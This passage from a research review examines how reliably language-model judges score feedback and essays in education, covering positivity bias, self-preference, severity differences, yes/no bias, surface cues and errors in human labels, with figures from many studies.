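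Yang and colleagues also report a correlation above 0.98 between o4-mini and a second judge, the open model Qwen3-30B. Two equally generous judges would agree just as closely, so this correlation is not evidence against positivity bias. It also hides disagreements on individual criteria. For the tutor model MiMo-VL-7B, the two judges' average totals were 2.75 and 2.78 out of 6, but o4-mini rated 34% of its replies brief enough and 72% coherent, while Qwen rated 59% brief enough and 58% coherent.

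*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026), which studies whether AI tutors treat students differently according to their background, reports the highest agreement between a model judge and human labels. Three education researchers labelled 180 tutor replies from 18 conversations in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and its agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.79 to 1.00 depending on the criterion, where 1 is perfect agreement.

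Their rubric replaces general impressions with signs that a rater can point to. A correction has a softened tone if, for example, it contains a hedge such as "not quite", praises the student's effort first, or uses a guiding question. A reply leaves the student something to do if it ends with a task that takes more thought than agreeing. Under this definition of tone, the three annotators and the judge all agreed perfectly. In the study by Scarlatos and colleagues, where annotators judged only whether the tone was positive or encouraging, the human kappa was 0.29. The studies differ in other ways too, but such a large gap suggests that the definition matters.

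However, some of the narrower criteria also require less. In the Eedi study, GPT-4 was least accurate at judging whether feedback correctly explained the student's error. Zhao and colleagues ask only whether the tutor's reply targets the error, so a well-aimed question is enough. None of their five criteria covers whether the tutor's explanation is true. An AI tutor could give false guidance in a gentle tone, end with a clear task and score well with both the judge and the humans. The results of Zhao and colleagues show that a judge can apply observable criteria consistently, but they don't test whether it would catch the fault that the judges of Python feedback often missed.

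The agreement figures may also be somewhat inflated. The annotators refined the rubric over four workshops by discussing disagreements, apparently about the same 18 conversations they later used to test the judge. They froze the rubric before giving the final labels, but it may still fit those conversations better than new ones.

Zhao and colleagues describe the judge as slightly lenient on whether a reply guides the student step by step and whether it leaves the student something to do. In their example, a chemistry tutor asked why a fluid is called "supercritical" and gave the reason in the next sentence. The judge gave credit for the question, while the humans gave none because the tutor had answered it. Zhao and colleagues don't report how many such cases there were, so the size of the leniency is unknown. The prompt pushed the judge toward strictness on revealing the answer, because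 it required the judge to assume in doubtful cases that the tutor had revealed something.

The question remains open for GPT-5, a newer and stronger judge. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026) compares GPT-5's ratings of replies by several tutor models, including GPT-5 itself, with those of LoMTL, a small model trained to rate tutors. GPT-5 judged that 76% of its own factually correct replies left the student a clear next step, while LoMTL judged that only 20% did. The researchers read the replies and noticed that GPT-5 often gave away the whole solution, which leaves the student little to do.

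GPT-5 was much stricter than LoMTL with some other tutors. It marked 87% of the replies by SocraticLM, a tutor model that tends to ask general questions, as failing to identify the student's mistake, while LoMTL marked 6% that way. GPT-5 was probably closer to the truth here, because the researchers also found that these questions often had nothing to do with the mistake. Its high scores for its own replies may therefore reflect self-preference rather than general leniency.

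The human check in this study was small. People chose which of two replies they preferred but did not score the replies on each criterion, so the check can't show whether GPT-5's scores were too high in general. The average kappa with human preferences was 0.44 for GPT-5 and 0.52 for LoMTL.

### How human disagreement limits the figures

Even a perfect judge would disagree with human raters who make mistakes. Suppose three people each give the right verdict on 90% of comments and make their mistakes independently. Any two of them will agree on 82%, and their majority verdict will be right on about 97%. A judge that is also right 90% of the time would agree with the majority on about 88%. Because this is higher than the 82% agreement between two people, the judge would seem more accurate than the humans, although it is exactly as accurate as each of them.

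*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in three collections of human ratings from software engineering, which covered code summaries, the notes programmers attach to a change, and code readability. Researchers had previously compared how well a judge agreed with the median human score to how well individual humans agreed with each other. The paper made this comparison fairer by holding out each human in turn and measuring how well that person agreed with the median of the others.

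GPT-4 agreed with the median rating less than a held-out human did when judging whether a programmer's note explained the reason for a change. GPT-4 scored 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa, and the held-out human scored 0.78. GPT-4 would seem better than a person if its score were compared with the humans' agreement with each other, which was 0.69. The judge that had done best in the original study scored below the held-out humans on all nine comparisons across the three collections, although the gap for readability could have been due to chance.

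A judge's apparent lead over human raters on the items they dispute most is not evidence that the judge is better than they are. For the most disputed code summaries, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the median score for content at 0.41 to 0.45, while agreement among the humans was about zero. This gap arose partly because He and colleagues had selected these summaries for the raters' disagreement, which guarantees a low figure for the humans. When they put a human in the judge's place and used the other raters to determine which summaries were disputed, that human had a similar advantage.

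The same problem affects studies of feedback. Zhao and colleagues compared their judge with the consensus of three annotators, which favors the judge. A fourth human might have agreed with the consensus more closely than the judge did, so the judge's agreement of 0.79 on two criteria isn't directly comparable with the humans' 0.81. Scarlatos and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing GPT-4 with each annotator separately and averaging the results. By this fairer measure, GPT-4 agreed with a human about as well as the two humans agreed with each other on incorrect statements and tone, and somewhat better on suggestions. It did worse on pointing out the student's error, the criterion on which it was too generous.

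When bad feedback is rare, an expert who wrongly rejects even a small share of the good comments can make an accurate judge look positively biased. For example, an expert might review 1,000 comments, of which 60 are bad, and reject 57 of the bad ones but also 19 (2%) of the 940 good ones. That makes 76 rejections, about the same share as in the Python study. A flawless judge would accept the 19 good comments, so its true negative rate, measured against the expert, would be only 75%. It would disagree with the expert on 22 comments and be more favorable on 19 of them.

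Jain and colleagues don't report how often two of their experts agreed, so there is no way to tell how much the experts' labelling errors affect their figures. Such errors can hardly account for most of the bias. For a flawless judge to have a true negative rate of 25%, about 340 of the experts' 453 rejections would have to be wrong. In 91 cases the experts objected that the comment referred to code that wasn't in the program, which is easy to check. But some of the comments that all 14 judges accepted may well have been good ones that an expert had mislabelled.

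### Newer judges

All of these studies of feedback used judges released in 2025 or earlier. The most recent judges were GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120b, and neither study that used them measured how often the judge approved feedback that humans rejected on a given criterion. The studies therefore can't show whether models released in 2026 are better at rejecting bad feedback.

He and colleagues tested three models from 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, on their software-engineering ratings. None was consistently better than the older judges. When the models rated whether a note explained the reason for a change, their agreement with the median human score was 0.60 to 0.64, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4. Human labels are most trustworthy for code summaries whose content all three human raters scored identically, but the models' agreement on these was only 0.52 to 0.68. The researchers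 reused the prompts from the original studies, which may have suited the older models better. Rating a summary of working code also differs from checking an explanation of a student's mistake, so newer models could have improved at one but not the other.

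## When is the judge too generous, and when is it too harsh?

A judge can score human feedback too low and model feedback too high, even when it applies the same rubric to both. Chen and colleagues found this when OpenAI's o1 scored teaching assistants' comments and its own. Judges usually score student essays too harshly, by an amount that depends heavily on the criterion.

### Teaching assistants and o1

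The comments came from an introductory Python course in which students read a short piece of code and explain in plain English what it does. Chen and colleagues chose 90 past answers to 15 such questions. Nine teaching assistants each commented on 30 answers, so every answer received three human comments, 270 in all. The model o1 wrote one comment on each answer.

One question showed a function that prints two numbers, the smaller one first. A student restated the code line by line instead of describing its purpose. The human raters gave full marks to a comment that asked the student to summarize the overall effect. Another comment mentioned in parentheses that the function always prints the smaller number first, and it scored zero on concealing the answer.

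Three of the researchers rated all 360 comments from 0 to 2 on each of the five criteria, without knowing whether an assistant or o1 had written them. They had practiced on three batches of 20 comments and discussed their disagreements. o1 then scored the same comments with the full rubric but without the practice, and it had to reply with only five numbers.

On the total score, weighted kappa was 0.55 to 0.58 between pairs of humans and 0.31 to 0.41 between o1 and each human. Humans and o1 agreed least on whether a comment identified a flaw in the student's answer, at 0.14 to 0.28, compared with 0.44 to 0.46 between humans.

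Human raters gave o1's comments an average of 8.50 out of 10 and the assistants' comments 7.91, with individual assistants averaging from 5.97 to 9.63. The judge scored the assistants' comments lower than the humans did and o1's comments higher, and both differences were statistically significant. Chen and colleagues chart the judge's averages without printing the numbers, but because the scale stops at 10, the judge can't have overrated o1's comments by more than 1.5 points on average. The two errors partly cancel when all 360 comments are pooled. The assistants wrote three times as many comments as o1, so the judge would look harsh overall unless it overrated o1 by at least three times as much as it underrated the assistants.

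The judge scored the assistants too low on acknowledging what the student got right and on giving guidance. It scored o1 too high on acknowledgment, identifying a flaw and concealing the answer. Acknowledgment was the only criterion on which it erred in both directions. The rubric for acknowledgment gives two points for naming something specific the student understood, one for vague praise such as "Good job", and none for missing or undeserved praise. Human raters also found this hard to apply. Each pair differed by the full two points on 14% to 21% of the comments, far more often than on any other criterion.

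This judge's scores would exaggerate how much a course would gain by replacing its assistants' comments with o1's. The human raters also scored o1 above the average assistant, but by only 0.59 points, and they scored two of the nine assistants above o1.

### Its own text, any model's text, or text that follows the instructions

The judge's preference for o1's comments can be written as a difference between two errors:

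preference = (judge − human, on o1's comments) − (judge − human, on the assistants' comments)

Comparing the judge with humans on the same comments accounts for any real difference in quality, and the subtraction removes the judge's general strictness. The result is positive in this study, but it doesn't show whether the judge was responding to its own text or to language model text in general, because o1's comments were both.

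o1's comments probably also followed the instructions more closely than the assistants' did. Both o1 and the assistants received guidelines matching the five criteria, but the assistants had no training in using them, and some largely ignored them. One mostly wrote "Incorrect answer" followed by the solution. A judge with the rubric in its prompt might reward a comment for visibly covering every point, no matter who wrote it. Length could matter too, since o1's comments averaged 61 words and the assistants' averaged 35.

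The highest-rated assistant, who was also a co-instructor of the course, wrote about 65 words per comment in a regular format that covered every criterion, and averaged 9.63. Another assistant wrote about 22 words per comment, usually without praise, and averaged 7.03. A judge that rewarded length or coverage should have scored the first assistant clearly higher, but o1 rated the two roughly equal. This is some evidence against both explanations, though it rests on 30 comments from each assistant. It also shows that the judge did not simply lower all human feedback scores by the same amount.

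A study needs at least two judges and two models writing feedback to separate a judge's preference for its own text from a preference for any model's text. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, uses a suitable method, holding an answer fixed and changing only the judge. If a model ranks its own answer higher than other judges rank it, the cause is self-preference, not the quality of the answer. Chen and colleagues tested only o1 but expect other models to show a similar bias, because earlier research found that judges favor text they find predictable, and models from similar families write in similar ways.

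*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) suggests that style matters more than authorship. Ten models judged sets of story constraints that models had picked from a shared pool, so there was no writing style to recognize. Without labels showing which model had made each selection, the judges didn't favor their own. When the researchers added labels, the judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another model's, even if the label was false. o1 saw no such labels in the feedback study, so it may have been responding to the wording of its comments. But picking story constraints is very different from explaining code to a beginner, so the findings may not apply to feedback.

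A judge also does not always overrate its own work. In *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026), GPT-5-mini wrote and then scored reports on racial bias in California sentencing. Overall, its scores were 0.05 lower than human evaluators' scores. For how well the reports described the limitations of the data, it gave 0.75 and the humans gave 0.94. A judge can also be generous to more than one model family. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), the judge gave work that people had produced with GPT models 3.85, while human raters gave it 3.52. It gave work produced with Claude models 3.56, while human raters gave it 3.40.

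### Choosing between human and model feedback

A judge can also show bias when it picks the better of two pieces of feedback. Jordan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *MAGIC*, used essays from practice material for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. The test's publisher had released a commentary explaining each essay's score. In the MAGIC system, five copies of a model each assess one aspect of an essay, and another copy merges their comments. OpenAI's o4-mini compared the system's feedback with the published commentary on five questions, such as which was more relevant and which would help the student more overall.

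Two of the researchers answered the same questions for 12 of these pairs, and a third settled their disagreements. Kappa averaged 0.58 between the two researchers, but only 0.14 between the judge and the final human choices.

Jordan and colleagues conclude that models prefer model-written feedback. Kappa for individual questions can show this preference, though averages of kappa can't. The judge, o4-mini, had a kappa of exactly zero on which feedback was more specific and actionable and on which was more helpful overall. A judge that always gives the same answer has a kappa of zero, and over the full set of essays o4-mini had chosen MAGIC's feedback every time on both questions.

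The humans sometimes chose the published commentary instead. With only 12 pairs, few combinations of choices can produce the kappas of 0.80 and 0.526 between the two researchers on these questions. In all of those combinations, the final human choice was the published commentary in at least three pairs on specificity and at least four on overall helpfulness. The judge therefore disagreed with the humans by choosing the model's commentary in at least a quarter of the pairs on specificity and at least a third on overall helpfulness. All of its errors favored the model, but 12 pairs is a very small sample.

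The feedback came from Google's Gemma 3 and the judge, o4-mini, was an OpenAI model, so this wasn't self-preference in the strict sense. Nor did the judge favor all model-written text. When Meta's Llama models wrote the feedback, o4-mini judged it more relevant than the published commentary for only 4% to 14% of the essays. Llama's feedback was shorter and less detailed than Gemma's, and sometimes took the form of an email. But length can't fully explain the preference for Gemma's feedback. Feedback from a single copy of Gemma 3 12B was slightly shorter than the commentaries, at 181 words against 198, and the judge still found it more helpful overall for 92% of the essays.

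### A claim about self-judgment that the measure can't support

Koutcheme and colleagues also looked for self-preference in their Python study, in which seven models judged feedback, including their own, on 57 faulty programs. They report that models judge other models' feedback more accurately than their own, and suggest that a bias toward positive ratings within model families could be the cause. The table gives the F0.5 scores, averaged over the criteria.

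| Judge | Other models' feedback | Its own feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The claim holds for five of the seven judges. Llama 3.1 70B did equally well on both, and GPT-3.5 did better on its own feedback.

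An F0.5 score doesn't show whether a judge's errors were generous or harsh, and it also depends on how good the feedback was. Koutcheme and colleagues used a version that weights the yes and no verdicts by how common each is. With this weighting, a judge whose verdict is always yes gets about 0.83 if 90% of the comments meet the criterion, but only 0.28 if 50% do. Such a judge would seem more accurate on its own feedback whenever that feedback was better than average, even though it gives all feedback the same verdict.

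This probably explains the exception. As a judge, GPT-3.5 had a kappa of 0.02, about what a judge would get by always answering yes. Human annotators found that the comments it wrote met 69% of the criteria, compared with 62% for the other writers. The same reasoning doesn't explain the large gap for Phi-3-mini, whose comments were about as good as the rest.

The procedure may also explain that gap. Before scoring any feedback, each judge wrote its own account of the bugs in the program, using the same prompt and settings that had produced its feedback. A model judging its own feedback was therefore probably comparing it with the same text, including any mistakes. It could approve those mistakes without preferring its own style. When the researchers gave the judges a correct description of the bug, GPT-4o scored 0.92 on its own feedback and 0.80 on other models'.

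### Student essays

The scores that models give to student essays show that they aren't lenient about everything.

*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) compared five open models with human raters on nearly 40,000 essays from three collections. ASAP 2.0 contains essays by American students in grades 6 to 10, each with one overall score. The other two, ELLIPSE and DREsS, focus on learners of English and have a separate score for each criterion. Each model scored every essay with a short prompt, which gave only the names of the criteria and the scale, and with a long prompt, which contained the full rubric.

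In all 30 combinations of model, collection and prompt, the model's average score was lower than the human average, by 0.05 to 1.57 points. The table shows the mean score difference for Llama 3.1 70B, the model that agreed best with the humans.

| Collection and scale | Criterion | Short prompt | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREsS, 1 to 5 | Content | +0.18 | +0.02 |
| | Organization | −0.24 | −0.40 |
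| | Language | −0.50 | −0.62 |
| ELLIPSE, 1 to 5 | Cohesion | −0.12 | −0.55 |
| | Syntax | −0.48 | −0.73 |
| | Vocabulary | −0.55 | −0.67 |
| | Phraseology | −0.74 | −1.07 |
| | Grammar | −1.04 | −0.95 |
| | Conventions | −1.05 | −1.03 |
| ASAP 2.0, 1 to 6 | Overall | −0.39 | −0.05 |

The model scored grammar and conventions (such as spelling and punctuation) about one point lower than humans did, a quarter of the range on a 1 to 5 scale. This bias was consistent enough to detect with only five essays. The model scored content slightly higher than humans did or about the same. Kucia and colleagues suggest that the humans made allowances for learners, while the models, whose prompts didn't mention the writers' age or first language, may have been scoring against the English of an ideal native speaker.

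The full rubric had opposite effects on the two kinds of scoring. On ASAP 2.0, where each essay gets a single overall score, it made all five models less harsh and improved their agreement with humans. On the other two collections, which are scored on several criteria, it made the models harsher in seven of ten cases, and the short prompt gave better agreement in seven of ten. Kucia and colleagues think that long definitions of several criteria interfere with each other when a model applies them all at once. But the collections also differ in their writers and rubrics, so the number of criteria may not be the reason.

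The effect of a holistic rubric on leniency appears to depend on the individual model. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 11 judges score the same Brazilian essays with one overall score and with five separate ones. The change moved some judges by up to 0.8 standard deviations in one direction and others by up to 0.4 in the other, so holistic rubrics do not make judges more lenient as a general rule.

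### How much judges differ in severity

Sunkavalli audited language models the way testing agencies audit human raters, fixing the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national high-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven gave lower scores than the human raters did. The exception, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 30 points too high, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 189 points too low.

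The human scores for the Brazilian essays came from online correction services that don't document their raters, so the neutral point between generous and harsh is uncertain. This uncertainty doesn't affect the 219-point spread between the judges. The comparison with humans is more reliable for English essays from an older ASAP collection, because two trained people scored each one. All 11 judges in that part of the study were harsher than the two humans on all four sets of essays, on average by 12% to 31% of the score range, while the two humans differed from each other by about 1%.

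Severity could change a great deal between versions of the same model. On the Brazilian essays, scores rose by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by 133 points from 4.5 to 4.6. The second version of Amazon's Nova Lite was 125 points more generous than the first. A developer who has measured the bias of one version can't assume that the next errs by the same amount, or even in the same direction.

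None of this shows up in the correlations with human scores, which were between 0.47 and 0.56 for all twelve judges. Averaging repeated scores from one judge doesn't remove the severity.

The audit also covered halo effects, which occur when a rater's overall impression of a text pulls its scores on separate criteria closer together. A judge with a strong halo effect could overlook a disqualifying fault in an otherwise good comment. In the planned comparison, the judges appeared to have a stronger halo effect than trained humans, but the two groups had scored different essays with different rubrics. When Sunkavalli had the judges score the same essays on the same criteria as the humans, no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more susceptible of the two human raters. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, and the paper offers no good evidence that language models have a stronger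 halo effect than people.

### Weak essays and strong essays

A judge that is harsh on average can still be generous with poor work. The judges scored the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points higher than humans did and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with six GPT and Llama models.

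Some of this pattern would appear even with an unbiased judge. Human scores are partly luck, so an essay that one person scored unusually low or high would probably get a score closer to the average from anyone else, an effect called regression to the mean. To remove it, Sunkavalli grouped the ASAP essays by one human rater's score and compared the judges with the other human. The pattern remained in two of the four sets, disappeared in one and reversed in another. Mathew and colleagues used the two sets in which it remained, so their finding is probably real for those essays, but it doesn't hold for essays in general.

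Mathew and colleagues also read essays that models and humans scored very differently. The models gave some credit to short, undeveloped essays for addressing the question, while humans gave them very low scores. But the models deducted points from well-argued essays for spelling and punctuation errors that the human raters did not penalize. A grammar checker flagged at least one error in every essay that received the highest possible human score.

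### Strict on the surface, lenient on substance

Whether a person or a model wrote the text doesn't fully explain which way the judges erred. People wrote the essays and the assistants' comments that the judges underrated, and models wrote most of the feedback that they overrated. But GPT-5-mini underrated its own reports, Llama 3.3 70B overrated essays by Brazilian students, and o4-mini usually judged human commentaries more relevant than Llama's feedback.

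The criterion being scored is a better guide than who wrote the text to whether a judge will be too generous or too harsh. *Judging the Judges: A Rasch Analysis of Human and Large Language Model Raters* (2026), a paper presented at the annual meeting of the American Educational Research Association, used a statistical model to estimate raters' severity separately from the quality of the essays. The language model was about as severe overall as the human expert, but relatively lenient on the development of ideas and harsher on language conventions. Llama 3.1 70B had the same tendency. GPT-4 also varied by criterion when it judged the mathematics feedback from Eedi, and was too generous on pointing out the student's error and too harsh on tone. In each case, one judge scored the same texts on several criteria, so who wrote them can't account for the difference.

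Judges therefore tend to be more lenient about whether a text's content is right or well developed than about its surface faults. o1 is an exception, since it underrated the assistants' guidance, which is a matter of content. The tendency is also only relative, so a severe judge may still score every criterion too low.

To tell whether a judge is too generous or too harsh, a developer has to compare its scores with human ratings, and the result can depend on which texts are used. If a developer had checked o1 only on the teaching assistants' comments, the judge would have looked too harsh. The obvious correction would have been to raise all its scores, including those for its own feedback, which were already too high.

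## Why would a judge approve faulty feedback?

Koutcheme and colleagues suggested three possible reasons why GPT-4 rated feedback more favorably than the teacher did in the Finnish study. GPT-4 may have missed errors in the students' programs, it may have used a different definition of an error from the teacher's, or some of the teacher's labels may have been wrong. Research on other tasks suggests that a judge may also tend to answer "yes", or that surface features of a text may affect the judge's score. These explanations predict different patterns of mistakes, so existing results can partly distinguish them.

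### The judge misses the student's error

Suppose a student has to count how many scores are 50 or higher, and writes this Python program:

```python
def count_passes(scores):
    passes = 0
    for i in range(1, len(scores)):
        if scores[i] > 50:
            passes += 1
    return passes
```

The program has two errors. The loop starts at position 1, so it skips the first score, and `>` leaves out scores of exactly 50. Suppose the feedback mentions only the loop. For the scores 50, 70 and 40 the right answer is 2, but the program returns 1 both before and after the student fixes the loop.

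A judge will reject this feedback as incomplete if it finds both errors, but it has no reason to do so if it overlooks the `>`. Overlooking an error can therefore make a judge too generous about completeness, but never too harsh.

On the other two criteria, overlooking errors should have the opposite effect. If the judge had missed the problem with the loop, it would have found nothing that matched the feedback's only point, and should have marked the feedback as naming no real error and inventing one. But nearly all of GPT-4's mistakes on these two criteria were wrong acceptances. To approve an invented error, a judge has to accept a false claim about the program, for example that `return passes` is inside the loop. Koutcheme and colleagues similarly tie GPT-4's accuracy on selectivity to whether it would invent the same error itself.

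Some direct evidence on feedback supports this explanation. In a preliminary check, GPT-4 was perfect at detecting unwanted content, such as a model solution that the prompt had forbidden, which doesn't require diagnosing the student's program. The best evidence is that GPT-4o judged feedback much more accurately when Koutcheme and colleagues gave it a correct description of the bug.

But skill at finding errors doesn't seem to be enough. Jain and colleagues describe Gemini 2.5 Pro as an excellent writer of feedback, which requires finding errors, yet as a judge it accepted nearly half of the invalid comments. (The experts didn't label Gemini 2.5 Pro's own comments, so its skill as a writer is only an estimate.)

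Evidence from other tasks suggests that ignorance alone leads a judge to reject good work as well as approve bad work. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), two small open models judged answers about solar cell research without an answer key. They accepted 46% and 58% of the wrong answers but rejected 41% and 22% of the correct ones. A third, more accurate judge leaned toward rejection, accepting 11% of the wrong answers and rejecting 31% of the correct ones.

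Models can also report errors that don't exist. Chen and colleagues describe a test by Estévez-Ayres and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 looked for three kinds of error in 52 Java programs. The models often found nearly all the real errors, but at best 44% of the errors they reported were real. A judge like this would reject some complete feedback because it would expect the feedback to mention nonexistent errors, and it might also approve feedback that contains them.

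A judge can rely on a false belief even when it is given the correct answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested this by replacing the reference answers to factual questions with ones that conflicted with what the judges had learned in training. Even strong judges often failed to follow the new references.

### The judge leans toward "yes"

In a yes-or-no question, a judge may be biased toward "yes" as a word, as the option usually listed first, or as agreement with whatever the question states. In the Finnish study, GPT-4 had to answer "Yes/No" on criteria that were all worded so that "yes" favored the feedback, so any of these biases would have looked like generosity.

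Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these pulls using twenty moral dilemmas and 1.35 million calls to ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models. The models said whether they approved of a course of action and, in separate calls, whether they opposed it. Huang also reversed the order of the options and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. The pull of each factor is

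b = p₊ − p₋

where p₊ is how often the model endorses the action when the factor favors it, and p₋ is how often it does so when the factor counts against it. Take a model that always answers "no". It rejects the action when asked whether it approves (p₊ = 0) and endorses it when asked whether it opposes (p₋ = 1), so b is −1.

The largest biases were toward "no". Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a b of −0.91, of which −0.70 came from the word and −0.21 from its position. With neutral labels, it had almost no preference for agreeing or disagreeing. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed almost no bias on the ordinary yes-or-no questions (−0.08), but with neutral labels it had a bias of 0.42 toward agreeing, however the question was phrased. That bias fell to 0.22 at a higher reasoning setting.

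Rubrics usually state what good feedback does, so a judge that prefers to agree could approve bad feedback. However, none of the judges in the programming studies was among Huang's ten models, and the bias varied too much between those models to infer one judge's bias from another's. Huang's moral dilemmas also have no answer that a model could check, whereas feedback on a program can be checked against the program.

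The study still suggests when a lean would matter. The pulls of word and position were strongest on dilemmas where the model had no clear preference, and Huang described them with the curve

p± = σ((θ ± m) / s), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's preference on a scale from −1 to 1, m is the strength of the pull, and s is how gradually the answers change as the preference changes. If m and s are both 0.2, an undecided model (θ = 0) endorses the action 73% of the time with the pull in its favor and 27% with the pull against it. For a model that clearly opposes the action (θ = −0.8), the figures are 5% and 1%. If judging feedback works the same way, a lean toward "yes" would do the most harm when the judge can't tell whether a comment is right. Missing the error would leave the judge undecided, and the lean would then make it more likely to approve the comment.

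A tendency to say "yes" regardless of content can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 also answered yes-or-no questions in the Eedi mathematics study and was too harsh on tone. Language models don't accept everything when they check code, either. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test in which twelve current models reviewed correct and faulty versions of hardware designs. The models each rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct versions, and all but one model missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones.

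Some evidence for positivity bias is weaker than it looks. In *SLMJury* (2026), the three best small judges made 60% to 65% of their errors by accepting wrong solutions, which the paper links to a "default accept" bias. But if 60% of the solutions were wrong, a judge with the same error rate on right and wrong solutions would also make 60% of its errors this way.

### The judge reads the rubric literally

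Human raters often know things that aren't in the rubric. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch compared human scores with those of three language models and two classifiers, which return probabilities without any text. The 5,003 judgments covered essays, chatbot replies and other answers, but not feedback on student work. On six of the seven collections with graded scores, all three language models and one of the classifiers, Jev, gave lower scores on average than the human raters did.

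The grammar scale for the ELLIPSE essays shows how this could happen. Its levels differ mainly in whether a text has errors "throughout", "many" errors, "some" errors and so on. The human raters had trained on essays by English learners in grades 8 to 12, so they knew roughly how many errors "some" meant for such writers. The judges had only the descriptions and a note that level 5 meant native-like facility. The language models and Jev scored grammar one to two levels too low, but cohesion only about half a level too low. The cohesion descriptions name specific features, such as transitional words.

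The same judges also rarely gave top scores. Individual human raters gave ELLIPSE essays a 4 or 5 out of 5 in 25% of their ratings, while none of these judges did so in more than about 4% of theirs.

A judge that reads a rubric literally is too harsh when human raters are more forgiving than the rubric, and too generous when they are stricter. One criterion required only that a chatbot's reply be understandable, and explicitly allowed it to be badly formed in other ways. Human raters still failed replies that contradicted themselves, such as one saying that the speaker didn't watch a show "but" didn't really watch it. Each of these judges passed at least 15 of the 23 replies that the humans had failed.

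Feedback rubrics can also support more than one score. A teaching assistant in Chen and colleagues' study told a student, "Super close!", and then questioned only the word "input", although the student's main problem was describing the code line by line. The rubric gives one point for identifying a less significant problem and zero for overlooking the key issue, and this comment did both. The human raters, who had practiced together, gave it zero, but a judge could justify giving it one.

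Rao and Callison-Burch call their explanation exploratory. They inferred the raters' unwritten conventions from the judges' mistakes and didn't test whether supplying those conventions would help. The explanation is also weakened by the result for the other classifier, Perplexity's Decider, which had the same rubric and no example essays but matched the human ELLIPSE scores almost as often as the raters matched each other. The researchers couldn't explain why. Chen and colleagues similarly didn't test whether practice examples would have brought o1 closer to the human raters.

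### Surface features sway the score

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added seven kinds of cue to answers without changing the content. For example, they labeled an answer as the work of GPT-4 or GPT-2, or added that 92% of reviewers had found it helpful or that 87% had found it unhelpful. Seven judges then scored the answers from 1 to 10.

Unfavorable cues lowered the average score by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and by up to 0.94 for the other judges. Favorable cues had little effect except on Llama 3.1 8B. A statement that the answer had been "carefully revised and professionally refined" raised that judge's scores by about 0.8 points, but praise from reviewers lowered them by almost half a point.

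Xu and colleagues also looked inside three open models. A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers compared the activations for the same answer with and without a cue, and found a direction in which the cue tended to shift them. Shifting the activations for an unaltered answer in that direction changed the score as if the cue had been there. Shifting them the other way for an answer with the cue brought the score back close to normal. Random shifts of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect.

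This is good evidence that surface cues can change scores through the model's internal processing. But these interventions used unfavorable cues, so they explain underrating better than overrating. The model was also scoring answers to test questions on subjects such as science and mathematics, not feedback.

*How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) compared six models' ratings with those of 321 Japanese high-school students, who had rated feedback on their biology answers from 1 to 3 on six criteria. The models and the students differed by at least one point in 387 cases, and the model's rating was higher in 372 of them. Messages written to cover everything the student needed made up about a sixth of the feedback but 41% of these overratings. The models also favored feedback with arrows and other symbols. Messages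 written to praise the student accounted for 17% of the overratings, about what one would expect if praise made no difference.

These results can't show that detail caused the high ratings, because the comprehensive messages also differed in content. The students also weren't experts, and may have disliked long messages that a teacher would have approved. Length may even be a sign of quality. Among the ten feedback writers in Chen and colleagues' study, those who wrote more tended to get higher human ratings (a correlation of 0.50), although with so few writers this could be due to chance.

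Familiar wording may be another surface feature that influences judges, and it could contribute to self-preference. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) suggests that judges underrate human-written code because it looks less natural to them.

### The human label is wrong

Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may be the human rater's. If so, they should be most common where humans disagree. Rao and Callison-Burch found this pattern among Jev's most confident errors. Of the 72 such errors on text that several people had rated, 62 were on items the raters had disagreed about. The language models usually gave the same "wrong" answer as Jev.

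An expert's list of errors may also be incomplete. In a study by Dai and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 gave feedback on data science project proposals, and a human assessor approved 90% of its comments on aspects the instructor hadn't mentioned. If the same happens with programming feedback, a judge that accepts a valid extra point will look too generous.

Human labels can be too lenient as well. Two of three raters gave an answer the top score for factual accuracy even though it said that an SD card needs no power supply. All the judges marked it down, and the language models correctly named the false claim, but the judges looked too harsh when compared with the human scores.

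Labeling errors may explain why every judge accepted some of the invalid Python comments, but they can hardly explain most of the bias in Jain and colleagues' study.

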